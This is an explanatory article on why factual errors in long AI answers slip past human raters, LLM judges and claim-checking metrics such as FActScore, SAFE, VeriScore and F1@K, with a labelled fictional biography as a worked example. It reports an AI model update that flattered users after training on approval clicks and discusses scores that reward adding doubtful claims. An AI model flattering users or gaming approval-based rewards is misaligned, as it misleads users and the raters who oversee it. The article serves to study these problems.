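# Factual errors in long AI answers and why evaluators miss them

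## Long answers, factual claims and the people who rate them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions with several paragraphs. These answers can contain dozens of factual claims, and often most are true and a few are false. Finding the false ones is slow, and the people and programs that grade the answers frequently approve them without finding the errors. Developers then use the grades to compare models and train new ones.

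A book published in May 2026 gives an idea of how such errors travel. An imprint of the American publisher BenBella Books released *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about what AI does to the public's sense of truth. A week later the New York Times reported that it had found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed, scattered among many accurate ones. The Miami Herald carried the report as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, an Axios article, compared the case to that of a reporter who covered AI and lost his job over AI-made quotations in a news story. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never written the lines that Rosenbaum's book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told the Times that the quotations attributed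 to her were wrong and did not appear in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited. Other errors were smaller. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview rather than in the book cited. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre began with his own phrase and continued with one he did not recognise.

Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and he acknowledged the errors. Landymore reports in *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit* that the book had gone through several rounds of editing and fact-checking, and Rosenbaum explained, "We look at it, it looks right." Three months before publication, Kirkus Reviews (2026) called the book "a brisk, conversational exploration of artificial intelligence". The reviewer complained that the links between the anecdotes were unclear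 and that the book was too easy on the big AI companies, but raised no doubt about the quotations, which nobody could have judged from the page alone. When Kirkus covered the scandal in May, Schaub repeated the magazine's verdict unchanged in *New Book on AI Contains Fake AI-Generated Quotes*. *AI Ethics*, a page on the affair from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, also lists press reports from the same spring on similar cases involving a leading law firm's court filing and a KPMG report.

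Rosenbaum received the quotations much as anyone receives facts after asking a chatbot a broad question. They were in fluent prose, and the false ones looked just like the true ones. The book differs from a chatbot's answer, though, because it passed through several human hands.

### Answers and claims

A *long-form answer* is a model's reply of a paragraph or more that makes many factual claims. A reply that only names the capital of Australia is either right or wrong, but an account of a scientist's life or a treaty's history includes names, dates, places and causes, and some may be wrong while others are right. A single verdict of "true" or "false" does not suit such an account, because "false" would put a biography with one error in the same class as one the model made up entirely.

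*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much later work by dividing each text into short sentences that each convey one piece of information, then checking them separately. The paper calls these sentences "atomic facts", but *atomic claims* is a safer name because some of them are false. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three atomic claims, about the city, the year and the prizes. Splitting an answer into such claims is called *decomposition*. The next step, *verification*, is deciding whether a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia, supports each claim. A supported claim is not necessarily true. The share of an answer's claims that are supported is its *factual precision*.

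### Raters, judges and reward models

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares model answers. Some raters are paid crowdworkers, who read answers on a website and fill in a form. Others are volunteers. On Arena, a public site formerly called LMArena, a visitor types in a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote, according to its *FAQ*. Someone who presses the thumbs-up button under a ChatGPT reply is also a rater.

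Raters usually give an *overall rating*, which judges the answer as a whole. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) describe this as the standard way of evaluating models on open-ended tasks. They distinguish absolute scores, such as four out of five, from preferences, which rank one answer above another. They acknowledge that the method's simplicity is appealing, but object that a single number hides any compromises the rater made and does not show why one answer beat the other.

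An *LLM judge* is a language model that does the rater's job. A developer gives it the question, one or two answers and an instruction such as "choose the better answer", and it returns a verdict in the same form as a human rater's. Judges are cheap and fast, so developers can use them where paying people would cost too much. An LLM judge in this sense grades the answer as a whole. The same underlying model could also do the narrower job of checking claims, so the two jobs are easy to confuse. *EAVer* (2026) presents a claim-checking system that instructs a model to split an answer into atomic claims, search for evidence where its confidence in a claim is not high, and mark every claim "supported" or "unsupported".

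People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on the ratings they have and use it to predict the rest. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) defines it as a model of human preferences that serves as the reward function, the source of the score that training tries to raise. Given a question and two biographies, it might return 2.1 for one and 1.4 for the other, predicting that raters would prefer the first. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses these scores to train a model towards answers that raters approve. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. A programmer can write the reward for a board game by hand, such as one point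 for a win, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for a good biography.

### One biography, two records

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the hydrologist Henrike Dallmeer and receives the following answer. Dallmeer, her book and the society that honours her are all fictional.

> Henrike Dallmeer was a German hydrologist who studied how rivers carry sand and gravel. She was born in Bremen in 1931, the daughter of a harbour pilot, and studied civil engineering in Hanover. In 1958 she joined the state river laboratory in Koblenz, where she built an artificial channel thirty metres long. Her textbook *The Moving Bed* came out in 1969, went through four editions and appeared in Dutch. The German Society for River Research gave her its gold medal. She retired in 1994 and died in Koblenz in 2006.

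Suppose also that a reliable reference work has a full entry on her, and that it agrees with the answer on everything except two points. The textbook came out in 1966, not 1969, and the society gave her its annual prize for the best paper, not its gold medal. Similar errors appear in real machine-written biographies. Min and colleagues quote one that dates the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 2023, when he had gained it in 2020, and another that lists the baseball player Eric Hacker as Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Such mistakes are close to the truth. A woman who started work in 1958 could plausibly have published a textbook in 1969, and the writer of a textbook with four editions could plausibly have won a gold medal.

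A rater now reads the biography, finds that it answers the question clearly and in good order, and gives it four out of five. Only the 4 is recorded, so nobody can tell why she took off a point. She may have doubted the medal, found the prose dry, or be someone who never gives fives. She might well have given a corrected version the same score. If she had compared the biography with another model's answer, the record would contain even less information. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page describes a collection of such votes in which each comparison is recorded as 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie or 1 for a win.

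A checker who goes through the same text claim by claim leaves a different record.

| Sentence | Atomic claims | Result against the reference work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | German; hydrologist; studied how rivers carry sand and gravel | 3 supported |
| 2 | father a harbour pilot; born in Bremen; born in 1931; studied civil engineering; studied in Hanover | 5 supported |
| 3 | joined the state river laboratory in Koblenz; joined in 1958; built an artificial channel there; channel thirty metres long | 4 supported |
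| 4 | wrote the textbook *The Moving Bed*; it came out in 1969; four editions; appeared in Dutch | 3 supported, 1 unsupported (the year) |
| 5 | received the gold medal of the German Society for River Research | 1 unsupported |
| 6 | retired in 1994; died in Koblenz; died in 2006 | 3 supported |

Eighteen of the twenty claims are supported, so the factual precision is 90%. The check also identifies the two unsupported claims, which an editor could correct in a minute. But checking took more work than rating, because somebody had to find a source and compare twenty claims with it instead of just reading six sentences.

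The check also doesn't measure how well the text reads or whether it leaves out the work for which Dallmeer's colleagues remember her. It counts the wrong year and the wrong medal as one error each, although the wrong medal would embarrass an obituary writer far more. An overall rating can in principle reflect all of this, but it reflects the two false claims only if the rater noticed them.

### What the ratings are for

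Ratings of long answers have two uses, and an unnoticed error does harm in both.

People's ratings are used, among other things, as evidence of a model's quality. Arena publishes a ranking of models based on its visitors' votes. It calculates the ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests, much as chess ratings do. Companies collect similar evidence in private. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a new version of ChatGPT to a small number of users before release and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use.

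The other use is in training. In the same account, OpenAI explains that during reinforcement learning a model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind of response more likely. Approval is only one of those signals, alongside correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the balance among them shapes the resulting model. Votes on public sites can also influence models. LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones get released, and it shares some of its data with the companies whose models it ranks.

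User ratings played a part in both training and testing in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had been trained partly on a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery. The update then did well in a trial with users, where such clicks are among the things the company measures. OpenAI released it and began to withdraw it within days. The fault was flattery, not false statements, but the same problem applies to factual errors. If raters like a quality they should distrust, or miss a fault they should penalise, a model trained on their approval will tend to do well in a test that measures their approval. Factual errors can also be harder to notice, since some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed that the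 new model's behaviour was slightly off, whereas a wrong year in a biography gives no such feeling.

If a rater misses the error about Dallmeer's gold medal, the model looks more accurate than it is. The rater's score of four out of five may also become training data for a reward model, where it counts in favour of everything in the answer, including the error.

How much a rater's inattention matters depends first on how many claims in a long answer are false and where they appear. It would matter little if errors were rare or gathered in one obvious place. Any count of false claims will depend on the source used to check them and on how the checker splits the text into claims.

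Even readers with every reason to look for false claims can miss them. Axios suggests this is partly because people easily catch absurd errors but miss convincing ones, and because double-checking can take up the time the tool was supposed to save. That would explain why hurried readers miss errors, but it explains less well how false quotations got through several rounds of editing and fact-checking in a book about truth.

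Raters who cannot tell which details are false can still see how many details an answer includes, so their ratings may reward the amount of detail even if they do not reliably reward accuracy. A shorter biography of Dallmeer that left out the medal, because the model had no good evidence for it, would have higher factual precision but would look less detailed.

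## Counting errors by splitting an answer into single claims

The check that found two unsupported claims in the Dallmeer biography is a small version of FActScore, a procedure that Min and colleagues published in 2023. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, trace the idea of splitting a text into small units of information to researchers who were grading summaries that way in 2004. FActScore applied the idea to chatbots' long answers, and most later systems for checking such answers also split the text, then find evidence, then give a verdict on each claim.

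### The FActScore procedure

Min and colleagues used biographies because they consist mostly of specific statements that few people would dispute and because Wikipedia covers people well. They chose 183 people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, with a range of nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. They then requested a biography of each person from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it writes. They excluded replies in which a system declined to answer.

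InstructGPT first split each biography roughly into single claims, and paid annotators corrected the splits. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. Some earlier researchers had labeled such sentences "partly supported", a label annotators tend to disagree on, while others had counted a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it was.

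A different group of annotators then gave each claim one of three labels. They marked a claim *irrelevant* if it had nothing to do with the person. Otherwise they looked it up in the English Wikipedia and marked it *supported* or *not supported*. Some irrelevant claims elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. Others came from PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the question. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims are counted in the total, so an irrelevant claim lowers a system's score as much as an unsupported one.

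If *A* is the list of atomic claims in an answer *y*, and *C* is the chosen source, the score of one answer is

> f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) ÷ (number of claims in A)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it did not decline. Dallmeer's biography scores 0.9.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula. It must be beyond debate whether the source supports a claim, every claim must matter equally, and the texts in the source must not conflict. They argue that biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, and that the method would not suit nuanced or contested subjects. The conditions did not always hold even for biographies. When the researchers examined thirty PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked unsupported, five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia. In one case Wikipedia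 was inconsistent and wrong, and in three the annotator had made a mistake. For seven, no single sentence on the page was decisive. One of these was the statement that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. The Wikipedia pages of Faye and the film do not mention each other, and the annotators took this as evidence against the claim.

Labelling was expensive, at about $4 per answer. The freelance annotators earned $15 to $25 an hour, and an average biography contained 26 to 41 claims. For a tenth of the data, two freelancers labelled the same claims independently. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Since two people using the same encyclopedia differed on roughly one claim in ten, an automatic checker can hardly be expected to match their labels more closely than that.

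### Replacing the annotators with a model

At four dollars an answer, human checking is too expensive for a developer who wants to compare a dozen models on hundreds of prompts. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, in which InstructGPT splits the answer into claims and a second model receives each claim followed by the words "True or False?". The results depend heavily on whether the second model also receives passages from Wikipedia. Without them, ChatGPT approved 82% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, where people had found support for 42.5%. With them, it approved 47.6%. Like the editors who approved Rosenbaum's quotations, a model that checks claims from memory tends to accept what sounds right.

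Min and colleagues report that their estimator comes within two percentage points of the human score. That score covers a whole set of biographies, so a wrongly approved claim and a wrongly rejected one cancel out. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims, but most of its mistakes were approvals of unsupported claims, so its totals were too high. A smaller model, combined with a statistical test of how likely each word of the claim was, made more mistakes in both directions, but its total was closer to the human one. The same combination scored PerplexityAI's biographies almost ten points too low. A good estimate of a model's average is therefore weak evidence that the checker found the wrong year in a particular answer.

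The original estimator also depended on commercial models, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-3.5 that split answers into claims. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the procedure to run on any model from the public repository Hugging Face. They tested four open models against the original human labels and chose Olmo for splitting and Gemma for checking. Olmo was a poor checker, giving InstructGPT's biographies a score of 67.1 when the human score was 42.5.

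With Olmo and Gemma, OpenFActScore's results for ten older models correlated above 0.99 with the original estimates, but the scores were lower. The same GPT-4 biographies scored 73.1 with the original estimator using ChatGPT as the checker, 59.9 with the original estimator using the smaller model, and 50.1 with OpenFActScore. Such scores can rank models well, but a finding that half of GPT-4's claims are unsupported depends partly on the checker.

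### Wider evidence: SAFE and BAFE

FActScore compares each claim in a biography with the subject's Wikipedia page, which leaves out many true facts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions the director of one of his films, *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page names the director but Flaherty's does not, so FActScore marks a true claim as unsupported. Splitting can make this worse by turning the sentence into "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to.

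SAFE, a system that Jerry Wei and colleagues presented in 2024, addresses both problems by searching the web and rewriting unclear claims. According to Zhao and colleagues, SAFE splits the answer into claims, and a language model rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with its title. The model then drops the claim if it isn't relevant to the question. Otherwise, it writes a search query, sends it to Google and reads the results, and by default it does this five times. Finally, it judges the claim against everything it has found. *EAVer* gives a total of up to thirteen model and search calls for each relevant claim, so Dallmeer's six sentences, which contain twenty claims, could need 260 calls.

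Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that the relevance step also removed claims that could have been checked, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) makes the same criticism. If a removed claim is false, it is never checked or counted as an error.

Zhao and colleagues built a cheaper checker, BAFE, to study how accuracy changes as answers grow longer. It drops the relevance step and checks claims in two stages. A model first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. Only the claims that fail are rewritten to stand alone and checked with a single Google search, and those that fail again count as errors. To test BAFE, three people with full internet access independently labelled 786 claims from biographies, and the majority decided each label.

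| Method | Evidence for each claim | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | five Google searches | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 |
| BAFE | one Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 |

FActScore disagreed with the majority on 236 of the 786 claims, SAFE on 122 and BAFE on 84. SAFE's additional searches did not make it agree with the majority more often than BAFE. Zhao and colleagues explain that many of the search results were duplicates, and that Google's short extracts often lack the context of a full Wikipedia page.

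The gap between FActScore and the other two is partly due to different definitions of "supported". Min and colleagues ask whether a named source supports a claim, while the annotators in this test asked whether anything on the internet does. If a true statement is missing from the person's Wikipedia page, FActScore correctly labels it "not supported" by its own definition, but the annotators label it "supported", so the test counts FActScore as wrong. The comparison was also run by the team that built BAFE, and it covers only biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page.

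BAFE's second level can only change verdicts from unsupported to supported, so it cannot correct a false claim that the first level approves by mistake. The agreement figure does not reflect this weakness.

### Claims that can be checked: VeriScore

Almost every sentence of a biography states a fact, but answers to other questions mix facts with advice, comparisons and opinions. Song and colleagues objected that FActScore and SAFE try to check all of this material. The "claims" that SAFE extracted from ordinary texts included "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". When the checker finds no evidence for a figure of speech or a private anecdote, the model loses a point even though it made no factual error.

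Song and colleagues built VeriScore in response. It extracts only *verifiable claims*, which they define as statements of a single event or state, with all the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "his" with a name without a separate rewriting step. Each claim then serves as a Google query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results. When three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE had extracted from the same texts, they preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. As one would hope, VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

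A verifiable claim is often larger than an atomic one. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim, which fails if any part fails. FActScore would check the founder, the year and the place separately.

Song and colleagues also asked people to judge 320 of the extracted claims against search results. The annotators found 176 claims supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The inconclusive claims were either too vague to check or had parts whose connection no result confirmed. Because contradicted claims were so rare, VeriScore groups them with the inconclusive ones in a single "unsupported" class. In this sample, ten search results could not settle more than nine out of ten of the claims in that class. Some of those claims were surely false, but the label doesn't show which, so a count of "unsupported" claims is not a count of errors.

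VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which tests a way to make models' long answers more accurate, uses it as the primary measure and runs it with GPT-5.

### Verifiers since VeriScore

Recent work has tried to make checking more efficient and to settle how large a claim should be. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore by training one model to extract and judge the claims together. *EAVer* (September 2026) groups claims that concern the same person or event, searches once for the group if it is unsure about any of them, and keeps a short note of what it found to reuse for later claims. The researchers trained it on 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 produced from claims with known labels. It needs about three searches per answer, compared with almost sixteen for VeriFastScore.

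The *EAVer* experiments also measure the *false support rate*, the share of unsupported claims that a checker approves. Plain agreement with people can hide these errors, because when most claims in a test are true, a checker that approves nearly everything will agree with people most of the time. On FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 claims labelled by people, the small open model Qwen3-8B approved 90% of the unsupported claims when it had no search tool. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE approved 66% of them, VeriScore 50% and FActScore 47%. VeriFastScore and EAVer approved about 36%.

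These rates cover only the claims that the researchers could match, by similar wording, to claims in the human list, so they leave out errors that a checker never extracted. Even among these claims, the best system in the comparison approved more than one in three of those it should have rejected. In a separate test, EAVer did worst on claims about which it had medium confidence, judging 67% of them correctly, compared with 80% of those about which it had low confidence. The paper suggests that half-familiar claims lead to broad searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 brings up pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a model can easily confuse the two.

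*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the dispute over the size of claims with a sentence stating that France, as of 2026, has 64.5 million inhabitants excluding its overseas departments. If the claim is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it loses the date and the exclusion, and a checker may reject it after finding a figure for another year or a wider territory. If the sentence is kept as one claim, the whole claim counts as wrong even when only the year is wrong. TriQua extracts a core statement with the date and the exclusion attached as separate *qualifiers*, checks them together and counts them separately, so a wrong year would make only one of the three units wrong.

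TriQua's measured advantage over VeriScore is small. When both used the largest of the Qwen models on 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore data, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, and VeriScore's by 0.090. But biographies contain many simple facts, so this test may understate the advantage on more complicated text.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that models often split sentences too far or change their meaning, so their system, *ElementCheck*, splits a sentence only when it has to. It first maps the connections the sentence makes between people, things and dates. If these are few and close, it checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each connection separately and searches again for those it cannot settle. A single refuted connection refutes the sentence, so ElementCheck keeps the context but returns to the all-or-nothing verdict on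 sentences that Min and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model learns to cut claims to the size the checking model handles best.

The underlying problem is that there is no agreed definition of an atomic claim. Schmidt and colleagues illustrate this by asking how many facts the sentence "The dog was brown and very tall" contains. Under detailed guidelines, they had two people split the same three German administrative documents into claims and had language models split several hundred more. The annotators, both human and machine, still differed widely in how finely they split the text. Three documents are a small sample, but an example shows how such differences affect the score. Suppose a checker replaces the claim about Dallmeer's gold medal with three smaller claims, that the society honoured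 her, that the honour was a medal, and that the medal was gold. The first is true and the others are false. The biography now has 19 supported claims out of 22, so its factual precision drops from 90% to 86% even though the text is the same.

Song and colleagues saw the opposite effect in SAFE. From one passage it extracted separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. An answer can therefore gain several points for one piece of information or lose several for one mistake.

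### Precision, recall and F1@K

A model can score 100% on factual precision by writing only one safe sentence about Dallmeer, such as that she was a German hydrologist. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the average number of claims and the share of declined questions next to the score. SAFE and VeriScore instead include the amount of information in the score itself.

They borrow the idea of *recall*, which in general means the share of what should be found that actually was found. For an open question nobody has a list of everything a good answer should contain, so the two systems use a target number of claims, *K*, in its place. If an answer has *N* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

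> precision P = S ÷ N
>
> recall R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1
>
> F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect precision cannot make up for very low recall.

When K = 20, an answer that makes ten claims, all true, has a precision of 1, a recall of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, and an F1@K of 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67. A second answer to the same question makes forty claims, two of them false. Its precision is 38 ÷ 40 = 0.95, and its recall is 1 because its 38 true claims exceed the target of 20. Its F1@K is 2 × 0.95 × 1 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 0.97, much higher than the first answer's score despite the two false claims.

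The long answer would still score higher with up to nineteen false claims out of forty. With twenty, its precision would be 0.5 and its recall still 1, for a score of 0.67, the same as the short answer with no errors.

| Answer | Claims | False | Precision | Recall (K = 20) | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Long, two errors | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
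| Long, half wrong | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Deleting a false claim always raises F1@K, because S stays the same and N gets smaller. Without the false year and the false medal, Dallmeer's biography would score 0.95 instead of 0.90 at K = 20. But a writer who knew which claims were false would have left them out, so a model has to decide whether a doubtful claim is worth including.

For answers that have not yet reached the target, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (N + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is greater than half the current score. The ten-claim answer scores 0.67, so adding any claim with more than a one-in-three chance of being true would raise its expected score. Most readers of an encyclopedia would want its claims to be more likely to be true than that. Some penalty for brevity is reasonable, since a reader who asked for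 a biography wanted more than one sentence, but F1@K penalizes false claims rather lightly.

The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it, for each kind of question, to the median number of claims that the tested models produced. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. Both methods make K depend on which models are tested. If newer models wrote twice as much and K rose from 20 to 40, the score of the same short, correct answer would fall from 0.67 to 0.40. Liu and colleagues say they left recall out of TriQua because choosing K is subjective.

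### False accounts made of true claims

Every method so far judges each claim separately and adds up the verdicts. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that every claim can pass even when the text as a whole is wrong. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each claim has support on one of the two pages, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, although the man it describes never existed. In another case, a model combined three men called John Hemming, and the result also scored 100%.

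Chiang and Lee proposed a corrected measure, D-FActScore. It first groups the claims that an uninformed reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits the group and checks all the claims in the group against that person's page alone. If the best match for "Dick Hanley" is the swimmer, the date of death becomes unsupported.

To test how much mixing up people who share a name affects factuality scores, researchers collected 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave models the Wikipedia passages returned by a search for each name and asked for biographies. Annotators then scored a hundred biographies from each of three models using FActScore and D-FActScore. Llama-2-13b-chat fell from 94.8 under FActScore to 78.4 under D-FActScore, while Tulu, another open model, fell from 91.9 to 83.2, which put it ahead of Llama. ChatGPT fell less,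 from 98.3 to 92.1, because it usually distinguished the people in the passages and wrote a separate paragraph for each.

The names were chosen for their ambiguity, and the models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such mergers occur in ordinary use. They do show that a checker can miss such mergers entirely. Even the automatic version of D-FActScore caught only part of the problem. It gave Llama a score of 86.4, while people gave it 78.4. It also relies on Wikipedia having one page per person. Chiang and Lee note that on the open web, a checker would first have to work out which profile and which list of publications belong to the same person.

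True claims can also make a false text when the connection between them is wrong. Chiang and Lee point out that a sentence could say Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true but the connection is nonsense, and neither FActScore nor their own measure evaluates it. Such connections may matter little in a biography, but they can be the main content of an answer about history or medicine. Song and colleagues quote the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, and observe that it can't be split into atomic claims without losing the point. A splitter would probably keep the impeachment, which is easy to verify, and lose the claim about the precedent.

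### Equal weights and missing facts

The assumption that all claims count equally is the easiest of the three to doubt. A medical answer with nineteen correct statements about a drug's history and one wrong dose would have a factual precision of 95%.

The score does not count omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose claims are accurate. It describes how she was excluded from the succession and declared illegitimate, but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. F1@K would not detect this omission either, because its recall counts true claims of any kind, so a few more sentences about Mary's relatives would raise it as much as the missing explanation.

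*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) addresses both objections by building a list of facts that the answer should have contained. The system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them with VeriScore's method and removes duplicates. A language model then scores each fact from 1 to 5 on *relevance*, which is how directly it helps to answer the question, and on *salience*, which is how central it is to the topic. The system rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two to get the fact's weight. Recall is then the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the list.

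Suppose the list for Dallmeer had only three facts. The first, that she was a hydrologist who studied how rivers carry sand and gravel, gets 5 for relevance and 5 for salience, which makes a weight of 2. The second, that she wrote *The Moving Bed*, gets 4 and 4, a weight of 1.5. The third, that her father was a harbour pilot, gets 2 and 1, a weight of 0.25. An answer that omits only the father and an answer that omits only the book each cover two of the three facts, so with equal weights both have a recall of 0.67. With the importance weights, recall is 0.93 for the answer without the father and 0.60 for the answer without the book.

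Jafari and colleagues applied the system to six models and three collections of prompts. Models covered the few most important facts better than the full list, a difference that an unweighted count would not show. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their figures support this for biographies and for LongForm, a mixed collection of writing prompts. But on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

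GPT-4o-mini's biographies got a factual precision of 13.3%, and no model did better than 14.1%. These scores cannot sensibly mean that six out of seven statements were false, because the system checks claims only against the documents it retrieved for the question, and most of the failed claims were missing from those documents, not contradicted by them. The low scores probably reflect thin evidence at least as much as bad biographies. Jafari and colleagues name the quality of the retrieved sources as the main limit on their recall measure.

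The weights also apply only to what an answer leaves out. When the system calculates precision, the false medal still counts as much against the answer as the false year. Jafari and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Miriam Wanner and others that weights precision by importance as well, which would address the drug dose more directly. In Jafari and colleagues' system, a language model judges how much each fact matters. This brings back some of the overall judgement that splitting an answer into claims was meant to avoid, although each judgement now applies to a particular fact that a person can inspect and dispute.

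## How many errors a long answer holds and where they fall

Min and colleagues reported in 2023 that InstructGPT's biographies averaged 26 claims with a factual precision of 42.5%, ChatGPT's 35 claims with 58.3%, and PerplexityAI's 41 claims with 71.5%. That is roughly 15, 14 and 12 failed claims per biography, though more than half of PerplexityAI's were just irrelevant. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so deleting every sentence with an error would also have removed a good deal of accurate text.

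Precision depended heavily on the subject. ChatGPT's precision was 80% for the people who appear most often in the texts that language models learn from and 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI's precision also dropped, by half, even though it could look people up.

In all three systems, precision was lower towards the end of a biography than at the beginning. Min and colleagues offered two likely reasons. Biographies open with facts that training texts repeat often, such as nationality and profession, and an early error may lead to later ones. If early errors cause later ones, catching the first would prevent many others, but if the model runs out of well-known facts, it would do better to stop writing sooner.

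### Error rates of recent models

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but their error rate depends on the questions and on what the checker counts as an error. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models have an error rate of only about 1% on LongFact, even without searching the web. Such tests mostly ask about subjects that many web pages describe in detail.

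Error rates are higher on questions from ordinary users. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares GPT-5 with older models on ChatGPT conversations in which the models could search the web.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
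| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These answers were fairly short, and the figures for whole answers leave out minor errors.

In a later OpenAI test that used prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, and 5.8% of its answers contained a major error, according to the news site AIGazine. The rates for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3% in the same test, but 4.5% and 4.8% in the earlier chart. Its rate of wrong claims was therefore about four times as high in the earlier test, while its share of answers with a major error was lower, so such figures are only comparable within a single test.

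OpenAI's newest figures, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), come from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra's answers contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that leave little time for reasoning. But OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use.

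HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, is harder still. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and good answers often require details that few web pages contain. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. The checker looks for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, including PDF files, and marks the claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it, so some claims that fail may be true. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the checker instead marks a whole answer as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

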